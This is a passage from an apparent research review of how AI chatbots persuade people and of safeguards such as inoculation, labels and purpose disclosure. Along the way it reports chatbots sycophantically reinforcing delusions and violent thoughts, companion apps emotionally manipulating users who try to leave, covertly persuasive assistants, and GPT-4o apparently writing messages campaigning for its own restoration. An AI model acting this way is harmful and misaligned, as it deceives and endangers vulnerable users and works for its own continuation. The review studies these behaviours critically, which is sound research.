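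The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts. The summary of results and the chart give a third of cases, while the main text gives 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since the chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence. Either rate would be alarming in a product, but we can't tell from 82 messages from at most 19 people how chatbots usually respond.

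*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that a forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people in one year for violent felony charges. According to the psychiatrist, chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crime, and both had developed messianic beliefs. The psychiatrist saw only people already facing charges, so the ratio doesn't measure how many chatbot users become violent.

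None of this shows a chatbot recruiting an ordinary person to a violent cause. In the best-documented cases, the person already had a grievance or a delusion, and the chatbot failed to challenge it or built on it. It therefore makes sense for safety tests to start with a user who has a grievance and check whether the chatbot makes it worse over many turns. A test that only asks the chatbot to write propaganda would miss this effect.

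### Spiralism

If a chatbot can't impose the sacrifices that a group can, its users might form a group that does. One example is Spiralism, a loose online movement whose members post about AI consciousness, hidden knowledge and "the Spiral", a symbol of unity and growth. Adele Lopez, who named it, described it in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and again in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* in March 2026, after reading hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts.

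The posts multiplied from about April 2025, when users of GPT-4o began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". Many signed their posts jointly with the chatbot. Lopez followed the accounts over time and saw the users' earlier interests fade as the AI took over almost everything they wrote. In about 30% of cases, they started a project, such as a manifesto, a campaign for AI rights or a forum. They also shared text that could bring out the same personality in someone else's chatbot. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* reports that followers form lasting relationships with one another.

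Spiralism therefore has a doctrine, a mission and something like recruitment. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) treats such communities as a sociological and theological matter as much as a psychiatric one. But Spiralism seems to have no entry requirements, no leaders who can expel people and no penalty for leaving beyond the loss of the chatbot and some online friends. Lopez found that about half the accounts had stopped posting about it within seven months of August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, which suggests that many people were able to leave.

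Spiralism is poorly documented. Lopez chose accounts because they showed the behaviour, and chatbots wrote much of the text, so it is often impossible to tell a believer from someone enjoying a game. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, but describes the number as uncertain. Nobody has published interviews with a sample of Spiralists, or a survey of one, that would show whether they lost friends, money or work.

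The evidence about where the ideas come from is better. Lopez produced similar behaviour in a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the movement became popular, so that model can't have learned it from Spiralist posts. Long, personal conversations about a chatbot's identity seem to lead models from several companies to bring up these themes, although nobody knows why.

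### Protests over a withdrawn model

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested in August 2025, then withdrew it for good on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it each day, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it, and that one woman told the BBC she had cried over the "death" of her AI husband.

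The protests are well documented, but it is harder to judge whether they show exclusive commitment, because people also campaign to save television programmes and discontinued chocolate bars. Signing a petition takes a minute and doesn't show whether someone has given up other relationships. Some of the grief was clearly sincere, which is a sign of attachment, but people also grieve for friends and pets without being exclusively committed to them. The campaign's size is also an unreliable guide to its strength, since an OpenAI employee noticed that GPT-4o had plainly written many of the messages asking for its return.

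OpenAI could have surveyed a random sample of regular GPT-4o users about their friendships, sleep and mood before withdrawing the model and again some months later, and compared them with users of other models. We would then know whether most regular GPT-4o users recovered quickly, found a replacement or were worse off.

### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Some companies sell chatbots as friends or partners. Replika's makers reported more than 40 million users in 2025. Moore and colleagues cite research that found companion apps using emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation. This is the closest a chatbot comes to penalizing a person for leaving, because it makes them feel that leaving will hurt someone.

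A plea at the end of a chat can prolong it, but that is very different from producing loyalty that shuts out other people. The plea might even backfire, since pressure to stay can provoke reactance. An evaluator could randomly remove such messages for some users and check after several months whether they spend more time with friends and whether they spend less time in the app.

### Loosening a group's hold

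Conversational AI can also weaken beliefs that set groups against each other. In a study supported by the Anti-Defamation League, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that it weakened belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. Those theories blame a whole people for the world's troubles, so they are a harder test than a dispute about the moon landing.

Another chatbot can also end a user's attachment to a chatbot. Lopez quotes a user who had believed for six months that several AIs might be conscious. When a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the claims, the user asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, and it replied that it had been trying to please. Lopez points out that this reply was probably sycophantic too. The reply still ended the user's belief, but the user had kept consulting other sources, which an exclusively committed person stops doing.

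These cases differ from the spirals largely in how the chatbot behaved. The debunking chatbot had instructions to argue against the belief with evidence, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with whatever the user says. Either may help someone who wants to leave a group, but only a chatbot that disagrees can help someone who is becoming more committed, and that person may switch to one that agrees.

Reducing a hostile belief is only part of loosening a group's hold on its members. A person can stop believing that another group runs the banks and still refuse to have people from that group as neighbours, or keep quiet about the change because their friends would be angry. Researchers testing whether a chatbot has reduced hostility should therefore also measure how participants feel about the other group and whether they would work with or listen to its members. They should ask again after participants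 have spent some months among their own friends.

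## Finding out who resists and why

An average shift of 8 points could come from everyone moving by 8 points or from one person in five moving by 40. Anyone who wants to protect the people who move furthest needs to know who they are. But researchers struggle to tell these cases apart, and struggle even more to predict who will move.

### Why one person's change is not an effect

The effect of a conversation on one person is the difference between their opinion afterward and the opinion they would have had at that moment without it. Nobody can observe both opinions. The change in that person's answer from the first survey to the second combines this effect with everything else that makes people answer differently the second time.

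Those other influences can be large. In the earlier worked example, answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, and each person's first and second answers correlated at 0.8. This means that even in the control group, who had a neutral chat, individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 15.8 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a quarter of that group will move at least 10 points towards the chatbot's side, and another quarter at least 10 points away.

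If a persuasive chatbot moves every person exactly 8 points toward its side, about 31% of them will still score further from that side than they did before. An evaluator who sorted people by their raw changes would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had persuaded some people, failed to move others and pushed the rest away.

Comparing the spread of individual changes in the chatbot and control groups partly solves this problem. If the chatbot moves everyone by 8 points, the spread will be the same in both groups. If it moves one person in five by 40 points and the rest not at all, the standard deviation of the changes rises from 15.8 to √(15.8² + 40² × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 22.5 points. A wider spread in the chatbot group is therefore a sign of uneven effects, although it doesn't identify the people who moved. Equal spreads don't rule out uneven effects, because the chatbot may have the most effect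 on people who would otherwise have drifted the other way.

### Why subgroup differences need so many people

To find out whose beliefs changed, researchers group participants by type of person and estimate the effect on each group separately. This takes far more participants than estimating one overall effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains where the 16 comes from.

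Suppose half the participants trust AI and half don't, and the chatbot moves the first half by 10 points and the second by 6. The average effect is 8 points and the difference between the halves is 4.

1. With 500 people in the chatbot group and 500 in the control group, the standard error of the average effect is 1.58 points, as before.
2. Each half of the sample has only 250 people per group, so the standard error of the effect within it is 25 × √(1/250 + 1/250) ≈ 2.24 points.
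3. The difference between the two effects contains the errors of both, so its standard error is √(2.24² + 2.24²) ≈ 3.16 points, twice that of the average effect.
4. The average effect is 8 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 5.1 standard errors from zero. The difference is only 4 ÷ 3.16 ≈ 1.3 standard errors from zero, a quarter as many.
5. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Making this one four times smaller takes 4² = 16 times as many people, or 16,000.

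The sample size needed depends on how much the effect differs between the halves. 4,000 people would be enough if the effects were 12 and 4 points, and the original 1,000 if they were 16 and 0.

An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference between groups that is half as large. If it does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true difference, because only an exaggerated estimate could have reached statistical significance.

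Small studies still often report such differences. The blog Data Colada suggests two main reasons. Some researchers keep dividing the sample in new ways until they find a difference. Others find a significant effect in one group but not in another, and wrongly conclude that the groups differ.

The second mistake affects an experiment on genetically modified food. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss the subject with a chatbot built on a DeepSeek model. They conclude that giving the chatbot personal details about participants helped mainly with those who already saw little risk in such food. The details added a statistically significant 0.26 points on a seven-point scale for that group and a non-significant 0.16 points for sceptics. But the difference between the two effects is only 0.11 points, with a standard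 error of about 0.15, so the details may have helped equally with both groups.

Even a well-measured difference between people may not have the cause it seems to. Researchers can randomly assign a conversation, but not a person's age or personality. If people who trust AI change their beliefs more, it might be because they are younger or care less about the topic, rather than because of their trust.

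### Trust, knowledge of AI and personality

Most studies measure people once or twice. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations for the Talk2AI project. Each person discussed the same topic with the same model every week, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how convinced they were of their original position and how much the conversation had changed their views.

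People's convictions hardly moved over the four weeks, and those who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. Their reports of being influenced varied more. People tended to report more change if they trusted language models, were agreeable or extraverted, or had a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. Trust was the strongest predictor. People with a high need for cognition may have reported more change because they are the most likely to follow a good argument, though they should also be good at finding flaws in one.

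The title claims more than the study can support. The study had no comparison group and relied on people's own reports of how much they had changed. An agreeable person might call a conversation influential out of politeness, and someone who trusts AI might assume it had influenced them. Carrillo and colleagues treat these reports more as a sense of having been influenced than as a measure of lasting change. Only 814 of the 2,545 people they invited completed all four conversations, so the results may not apply to people who are less willing to talk with chatbots.

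The experiment on genetically modified food found that people who rated themselves as more experienced with AI changed their views less. Among the sceptics, those who rated their knowledge of AI more highly changed their views more. Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI makes people more willing to trust it, while frequent use exposes its mistakes.

Differences in starting attitudes could explain these results at least as well. Sceptics with less AI experience and those with more AI knowledge both began with a less favourable view of the food, and both showed larger gains. Greater trust in science went with higher starting attitudes and smaller gains. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if everyone were equally persuadable, and people who start near the top of a scale also have less room to rise. Everyone in the experiment talked to the chatbot about the food,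 so there was no control group that could rule this out.

Two other studies cast doubt on trust and personality as predictors. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave Americans an AI assistant that, for some of them, quietly argued against their position on a universal basic income. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that none of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) predicted how much a chatbot persuaded people.

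The table sets these results beside those of Nai and colleagues, whose participants read written counterarguments on climate policy and trade without any AI.

| Characteristic | More change | Less change | No clear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Carrillo and colleagues | | Velez and colleagues |
| Knowledge of AI | Xi and colleagues (sceptics only) | | *Personalized to Persuade* |
| Experience with AI | | Xi and colleagues | |
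| Agreeableness | Carrillo and colleagues | Nai and colleagues (switching sides) | *Personalized to Persuade* |
| Extraversion | Carrillo and colleagues, Nai and colleagues (switching sides) | | *Personalized to Persuade* |
| Conscientiousness | | Nai and colleagues | *Personalized to Persuade* |

The results for agreeableness conflict most directly, but Nai and colleagues measured actual changes of opinion, not reported ones. Among people whose opinions moved towards the argument, agreeable people were less likely to switch sides. Nai and colleagues suggest that agreeable people concede a little to avoid a quarrel without really changing their minds. The same habit could lead agreeable people to tell a researcher that a chatbot had influenced them.

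Knowledge of AI is the only characteristic in the table that researchers can easily change. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people randomly assigned to an exercise in which they played the role of a model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. Because assignment was random, this is better evidence than any comparison of people who already differ in their knowledge of AI.

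### Age, education and prior views

There is little good evidence on age. Older people in Talk2AI tended to hold their positions with more conviction, but age was not an important predictor of how much change people reported. In the study of genetically modified food, older sceptics liked the food less than younger ones did, and sceptics with a master's degree or higher liked it more. However, Xi and colleagues did not test whether age or education affected how much people's attitudes changed. Their sample was poorly suited to such a test, since only 2% of participants were over 55 and 94% had some college education. It is therefore hard to say how much it matters when experimental groups differ in age, as they did in the multi-agent study of social issues.

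A person's starting position has a clearer effect, but not in a consistent direction. Velez and colleagues also gave some participants one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. It moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, each away from their own view. When the assistant argued covertly, opponents moved more than supporters, by 0.057 compared with 0.022. This is probably partly because the assistant could slip in arguments for a basic income more easily than arguments against one, so opponents heard more arguments against their view than supporters did. Opponents also moved further in the earlier American experiment on tuition and the minimum wage. Which side looks more resistant seems to depend on the quality and number of the arguments it hears.

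Strong opinions don't reliably protect people either. The covert effect was about the same whether people started with moderate or extreme views. The open conversation may have moved people with extreme views less, but this result depended on how Velez and colleagues analyzed the data.

One reason for the confusion is that people can give extreme answers without holding them firmly. Someone may tick "strongly agree" about a basic income after ten seconds' thought, while someone who has read about it for years may only "slightly agree" but be unwilling to change their mind. An evaluator should ask separately how certain people are, how much the issue matters to them and how much they have thought about it.

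### What resisters tell the chatbot

Transcripts can suggest why someone did not change their mind, while surveys can show only that they didn't. Wardle and colleagues read the published conversations between DebunkBot and people who believed a conspiracy theory, and looked closely at those who resisted. They found that resistance was especially important among the people most invested in their theory.

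Some of these people treated the chatbot as gullible. One complained that it took anything written down as the truth, and another told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism: attributing human failings to a machine and dismissing it because of them. Researchers have more often studied the opposite effect, in which people trust a machine more because it seems human.

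Other participants objected to the chatbot's sources. One was reluctant to accept official government sources as proof of openness. Someone who believes the government is hiding something will hardly count an official denial as evidence, so more denials won't help. A chatbot might do better with evidence from a source the person already trusts.

A third group objected to the conversation itself. One participant wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Others assumed that liberals had programmed every chatbot. These replies look more like reactance or avoidance than counterarguing.

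These quotations illustrate kinds of resistance but don't show how common each kind is. They also can't show whether distrust made people resist, since someone who dislikes a conclusion may look for faults in whoever is defending it.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen participants a reason to distrust ChatGPT. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT argued for the economists' position over three rounds, some participants read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also included facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him beside a politician from that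 party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (interval 16% to 40%). That warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. A general notice that AI can be biased made no detectable difference.

The warned participants wrote more and argued more than the others, which suggests that they were defending their position rather than just ignoring a source they distrusted. The warning worked about equally well on strong and weak partisans, and on people who trusted AI a lot or a little. But with only about 540 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between these groups.

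### The dispute over backfire

Angry replies could mean that a failed attempt at persuasion left people more convinced than before. Wardle and colleagues worry that this happened to some of DebunkBot's resisters, but they describe the research on such backfire effects as contested.

The idea became famous through a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students mock news articles suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and added a correction to some of them. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. A popular explanation was that their political identity made the correction hard to accept. Accepting it would have meant siding against their own party, so they defended the claim and convinced themselves further.

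Later researchers had great difficulty replicating the effect. In 2019 Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported experiments with more than 10,000 people on 52 issues, chosen because they seemed likely to provoke backfire. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. In 2022 Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that apparent backfire was more common on questions that people answered inconsistently when asked more than once. We would expect this pattern if much of the apparent backfire is noise, as with the 31% who seemed to move the wrong way in the worked example.

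In the 2023 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Alexander Coppock, then a political scientist at Yale, found across many experiments that people who began on opposite sides of an issue moved in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when given the same information. This contradicted a classic 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and both reported more extreme views afterward. That study relied on students' own judgments of how much their views had changed. When Andrew Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different evidence and compared their actual opinions, the two sides did not move apart. Talk2AI has the same weakness as the 1979 study, because it also relied on people's own judgments of how much they had changed.

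People whose beliefs move in parallel still disagree afterwards. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true, another thinks it is 80% likely, and both accept evidence that doubles the odds. The first moves to 33% and the second to 89%, which leaves them 56 percentage points apart. An onlooker might think that the evidence had no effect, or that neither person had listened, even though both moved towards the claim.

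The AI experiments mostly fit this account. Republicans and Democrats both moved towards the economists' position, and people on both sides of the basic income question moved towards the arguments they heard. Chatbots have also weakened beliefs that people held as part of their religious or ethnic identity.

All of this is consistent with some people barely moving. Coppock's finding is about the average of each camp, and a camp can move 8 points on average while most of its members stay where they are. Averages also can't rule out backfire in a small minority. If 5% of people moved 10 points the wrong way, they would lower the average by only half a point. But to show that these people exist, a researcher would have to predict who they are beforehand and compare them with similar people who had no persuasive conversation, rather than just point to everyone who moved backwards.

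Identity still seems to matter, though it may work mainly by changing how much people trust the source. The political warning made ChatGPT's arguments less effective but didn't reverse their effect, even though ChatGPT's instructions stayed the same.

### Following a belief turn by turn

Surveying people only before and after a conversation also misses how their beliefs change during it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to re-rate their belief in claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" after every message from GPT-5.

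Researchers sorted 84 people by how their belief changed over time. Forty-four ended only about 4 points closer to the chatbot's side on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer, with most of the movement early in the conversation and some drift back later. The average for everyone was about 23 points, which describes neither group well.

This resembles the case in which one person in five moves by 40, but it doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. The sorting method divides participants into groups even when their changes vary smoothly from small to large, much as a teacher can divide any class into tall and short pupils. Each person discussed only one claim, so someone who barely moved might have moved a long way on another. Answering the same question repeatedly may also encourage people to settle on an answer.

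Moore and colleagues also found that messages that relied more on authority were associated with less persuasion, both among 32 of their own participants and in 750 debates from an earlier study. That fits the complaints about official sources in the DebunkBot transcripts. But a chatbot may also appeal to authority because the person is already resisting its arguments.

They then built a simulated person for evaluators to test chatbots on. It represents an opinion as a small network, in which belief in the main claim depends on a few related beliefs. For instance, someone who thinks that short videos damage attention is more likely to think that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into separate claims. The program raises or lowers the related beliefs according to how relevant and forceful each claim is, then recalculates belief in the main claim.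 A language model then writes a reply that matches the new belief.

The simulation is most useful as a warning about a cheaper method, asking an ordinary language model to play a person. These models changed their answers when a persuader simply repeated that the claim was true or false. On a question about internet censorship, this repetition moved one model by 89 points, although GPT-5's real arguments had hardly moved it. The repetitive persuader ranked first or second out of six when tested on these models, above most of the leading AI models, but last when tested on the network. Evaluators who use ordinary models as test subjects could therefore produce badly misleading rankings of chatbots.

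The network is less useful for finding out who resists. Its designers decided in advance that some simulated people would respond to logic, some to emotion and some to authority, so it can't show whether real people differ in this way. When Moore and colleagues tested the network against individual people with similar starting beliefs, its predictions were only slightly more accurate than those of the ordinary models.

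### Whether some people are generally easier to persuade

The best evidence for a stable trait comes from Talk2AI. The characteristics that Carrillo and colleagues measured accounted for about 17% of the variation in reported opinion change, and allowing for other lasting differences between participants raised this to 55%. This means that people who reported being influenced one week tended to report it again in later weeks. But they discussed the same topic with the same model each time, so people who were open-minded about climate change may not have been open-minded about other topics. Some people also choose high numbers on any scale, which could make them look consistently easy to influence.

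Other evidence suggests that circumstances matter more than stable traits. A few sentences about political bias made people harder to persuade, whatever their personalities. In the 1981 experiment on compulsory exams, students paid much more attention to the quality of the arguments when they thought the exams would affect them. Researchers randomly assigned the circumstances in both cases, so stable traits can't explain the difference. The effects of the proposed traits also reverse or disappear from one study to the next.

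A general tendency to be persuaded may still exist, but it is probably modest, given the current evidence. To measure it properly, researchers could have each person discuss several unrelated topics with a chatbot and randomly assign each conversation to be persuasive or neutral. If the trait is real, people whose views shift more than average on one topic should also shift more on the others, and this link should be stronger after persuasive conversations than after neutral ones. The neutral conversations would show how much of the link comes from people whose answers vary even without persuasion.

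Until someone runs such a study, evaluators shouldn't use a personality test to decide which users need protection. They would learn more by asking users how certain they are about the topic, what they think the chatbot is, and whose side they think it is on.

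## Strengthening resistance and limiting machine influence

A good safeguard makes misleading persuasion less effective without making people reject accurate information. Researchers often test only whether it weakens persuasion. They warn people, have a chatbot try to persuade them, and count the warning as a success if their opinions change less. A warning that made people distrust everything would also pass that test.

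Suppose a chatbot makes 100 accurate claims and 100 misleading ones, and a warning halves the chance that users accept a claim of either kind.

| | Accepted without the warning | Accepted with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accurate claims | 80 | 40 |
| 100 misleading claims | 40 | 20 |

The warning prevents 20 mistakes and causes 40. If 90% of claims were accurate, the warning would prevent 20 mistakes in every 1,000 claims and cause 360. An evaluator who tested only the misleading claims would conclude that the warning halved the harm.

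At least one real warning has done this kind of harm. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to stay truthful while correcting economic misconceptions. Their warning about political bias weakened those corrections, so people missed out on accurate information. The warning also made them less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

### Inoculation

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He chose beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments in favour of the belief, while others read weak arguments against it along with refutations. When a stronger attack came later, the refutations protected the belief better than the supporting arguments did. McGuire argued that people don't prepare to defend a belief until they see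 that someone might attack it.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation also protects people against arguments it didn't cover. This matters for chatbots because they can produce new arguments in every conversation.

Prebunking often teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques instead of particular false claims. In one field experiment, researchers ran 90-second videos as YouTube ads, showing about 5.4 million users mild examples of emotional language, false choices and scapegoating. Viewers who answered a question within a day recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often than people who had not seen a video.

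Inoculation protects people from misinformation fairly well without making them reject the truth. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculated people rated misinformation 0.36 standard deviations less credible and real information 0.20 more credible. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, these would be changes of 9 and 5 points. However, inoculation did not reliably make people less willing to share misinformation.

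Other studies are less encouraging. Some have found that inoculated people become more inclined to call any statement false. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* checked for this and found no meaningful change in how people judged true statements. But the benefit was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, and appeared only for false statements that favoured delaying climate action. People may also recognise a technique when a researcher asks about it but miss it in ordinary reading. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested inoculation against emotional manipulation in a more realistic setting and found it did little.

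The protection also fades. In 2025 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with more than 11,000 people. Written and video inoculations could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off sooner. Short reminders helped people remember the lesson and made the protection last longer.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* points out that inoculation also requires someone to anticipate the tactics. Lessons about scapegoating may help little against a chatbot that persuades mainly by giving many relevant facts. A more suitable lesson might show people a one-sided case made entirely of true statements, then reveal what it left out. Researchers could test such a lesson by then having a chatbot argue for both true and false conclusions.

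### Acting out how a model learns

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (April 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. Players first predict the next word from a list of candidates with probabilities, then answer questions by imitating sample answers, and finally pick which of two acceptable replies a scoring system rates higher. Wrong answers raise the player's "loss", the measure of error that developers try to reduce in real training. Some examples show how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

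The researchers analysed results from 274 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to play LLMimic or watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI, and then to talk to one of three chatbots. One chatbot asked for donations to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, as a scammer might, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose a hotel and promoted certain ones as "featured". The table shows how often each chatbot succeeded.

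| Chatbot's aim | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 76% | 69% |
| Payment to a scammer | 32% | 26% |
| Choice of a featured hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three | 59% | 48% |

The 42% reduction is in the odds of being persuaded. The share of people persuaded fell by about a fifth, from 59% to 48%. The evidence for any reduction is fairly weak. After adjustment for factors such as education and experience with AI, the interval for the reduction in odds runs from 4% to 65%. Without these adjustments, the difference between the two shares is 11 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 23. About 2 of those points arise because more LLMimic players happened to meet the scammer chatbot, which persuaded the fewest people. The difference was not significant for any of the three chatbots on its own.

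LLMimic players also rated their AI literacy higher than the video group did, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. These ratings may partly measure confidence, because they were based on statements such as "I know the most important concepts of the topic 'AI'". Neither literacy ratings nor trust in AI predicted who gave in, and the game did not lower trust any more than the video did, so it is unclear why LLMimic would work.

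The experiment also does not show that LLMimic helps people tell good requests from bad ones. It reduced donations to a real charity about as much as payments to a scammer, which the researchers acknowledge looks like general resistance. Among people who agreed to pay, LLMimic players offered more to the charity on average ($72 compared with $63) and less to the scammer ($43 compared with $61). These averages are weak evidence of better judgment because only 11 people in each group agreed to pay the scammer, and everyone knew the money was imaginary. The effect may also fade over time, as it does with inoculation, and the researchers did not retest anyone later to check.

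### Telling people they are talking to a machine

Labels take much less effort than lessons, but a label that only identifies a chatbot as AI seems to do very little to limit its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

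*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that labels made no significant difference to how far written messages moved opinions. The study showed 1,601 Americans messages by GPT-4o about policies such as paying student athletes, and attributed the message to an expert AI, a human policy expert or nobody. Labels could have mattered more here because the author of a written message is less obvious. When the study named no author, 39% of readers assumed it was a human and 31% an AI.

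Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. But people's ratings of an argument can differ from its effect on their opinions.

Other researchers have told people that a chatbot was human. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim. They told some people it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and expert descriptions. Only 45% of the people told it was an expert clearly described their partner as human afterwards,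 and 21% suspected an AI, but the result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If these people were more suspicious in general, excluding them would make the human label look more effective than it was. Their starting beliefs were similar to those of the other participants, but they could still have been more suspicious.

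*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies that found the opposite. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought their partner was an AI and others thought it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. People argued less with the supposed AI and were more persuaded by it. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with a machine whose position they think is fixed. In pilot studies, many people described AI as having hard-coded views or no real opinions.

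The table shows how the AI label or description changed persuasion in each case. A minus sign means the AI label made the chatbot or message less persuasive.

| Experiment | Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label | 0.1 (90% interval −2.0 to 2.1) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | 0.1 (−1.7 to 2.0) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human expert | −1.0 (−2.9 to 0.8) |
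| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Human | −5.9 (−9.2 to −2.6) |
| Tomaino | Human | More persuasive |

These results can all be true. People already know that an obvious chatbot is an AI, so labeling it should have no effect. Making people believe that a chatbot is human does change what they think they are talking to, which could make it more or less persuasive. People may argue less with an AI, which would make it more persuasive, but they may also trust it less.

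Suppose that in a typical debate, labeling an AI as such makes people argue with it less, which adds 3 points to its effect, and trust it less, which removes 3. The label then appears to do nothing. In a debate about the best time to exercise, trust may hardly matter, which leaves the 3-point gain. In one about COVID-19, people may be especially wary of a machine's claims, so the loss from lower trust could exceed the gain.

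The evidence supports the part about trust better than the part about arguing. Participants in the COVID-19 study saw the supposed AI as less neutral, and this was associated with smaller changes in belief. But there was no sign that they argued less with it. Boissin and colleagues found that people used a slightly narrower vocabulary with a supposed AI but no fewer words that link arguments. Perhaps people defend a conspiracy theory against any challenger but argue less with an AI about exercise. Boissin cautions in an interview with Dolan (2025), *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the source may still matter in other settings.

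Researchers could test Tomaino's explanation by telling a random half of participants that the chatbot changes its position when someone gives it a good reason. If the explanation is right, those people should argue more and be less persuaded. Designing chatbots to invite objections might then be an easy safeguard, provided that it did not also make people less persuaded by accurate corrections.

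### Disclosing the purpose of a chatbot

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its influence much more than telling them it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These people argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were no angrier and did not leave sooner. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, so campaigns have a reason to avoid this kind of disclosure.

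A general warning can have a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking with the chatbot, some participants read that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the chatbot would take did not detectably change the effect further.

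The chatbots usually argued against people's existing views, so some of the change in opinion was probably regression to the mean. A warning can't prevent regression to the mean, so the warning may have removed more than 48% of the actual persuasion. The absolute reduction was small, about 2 points out of 100.

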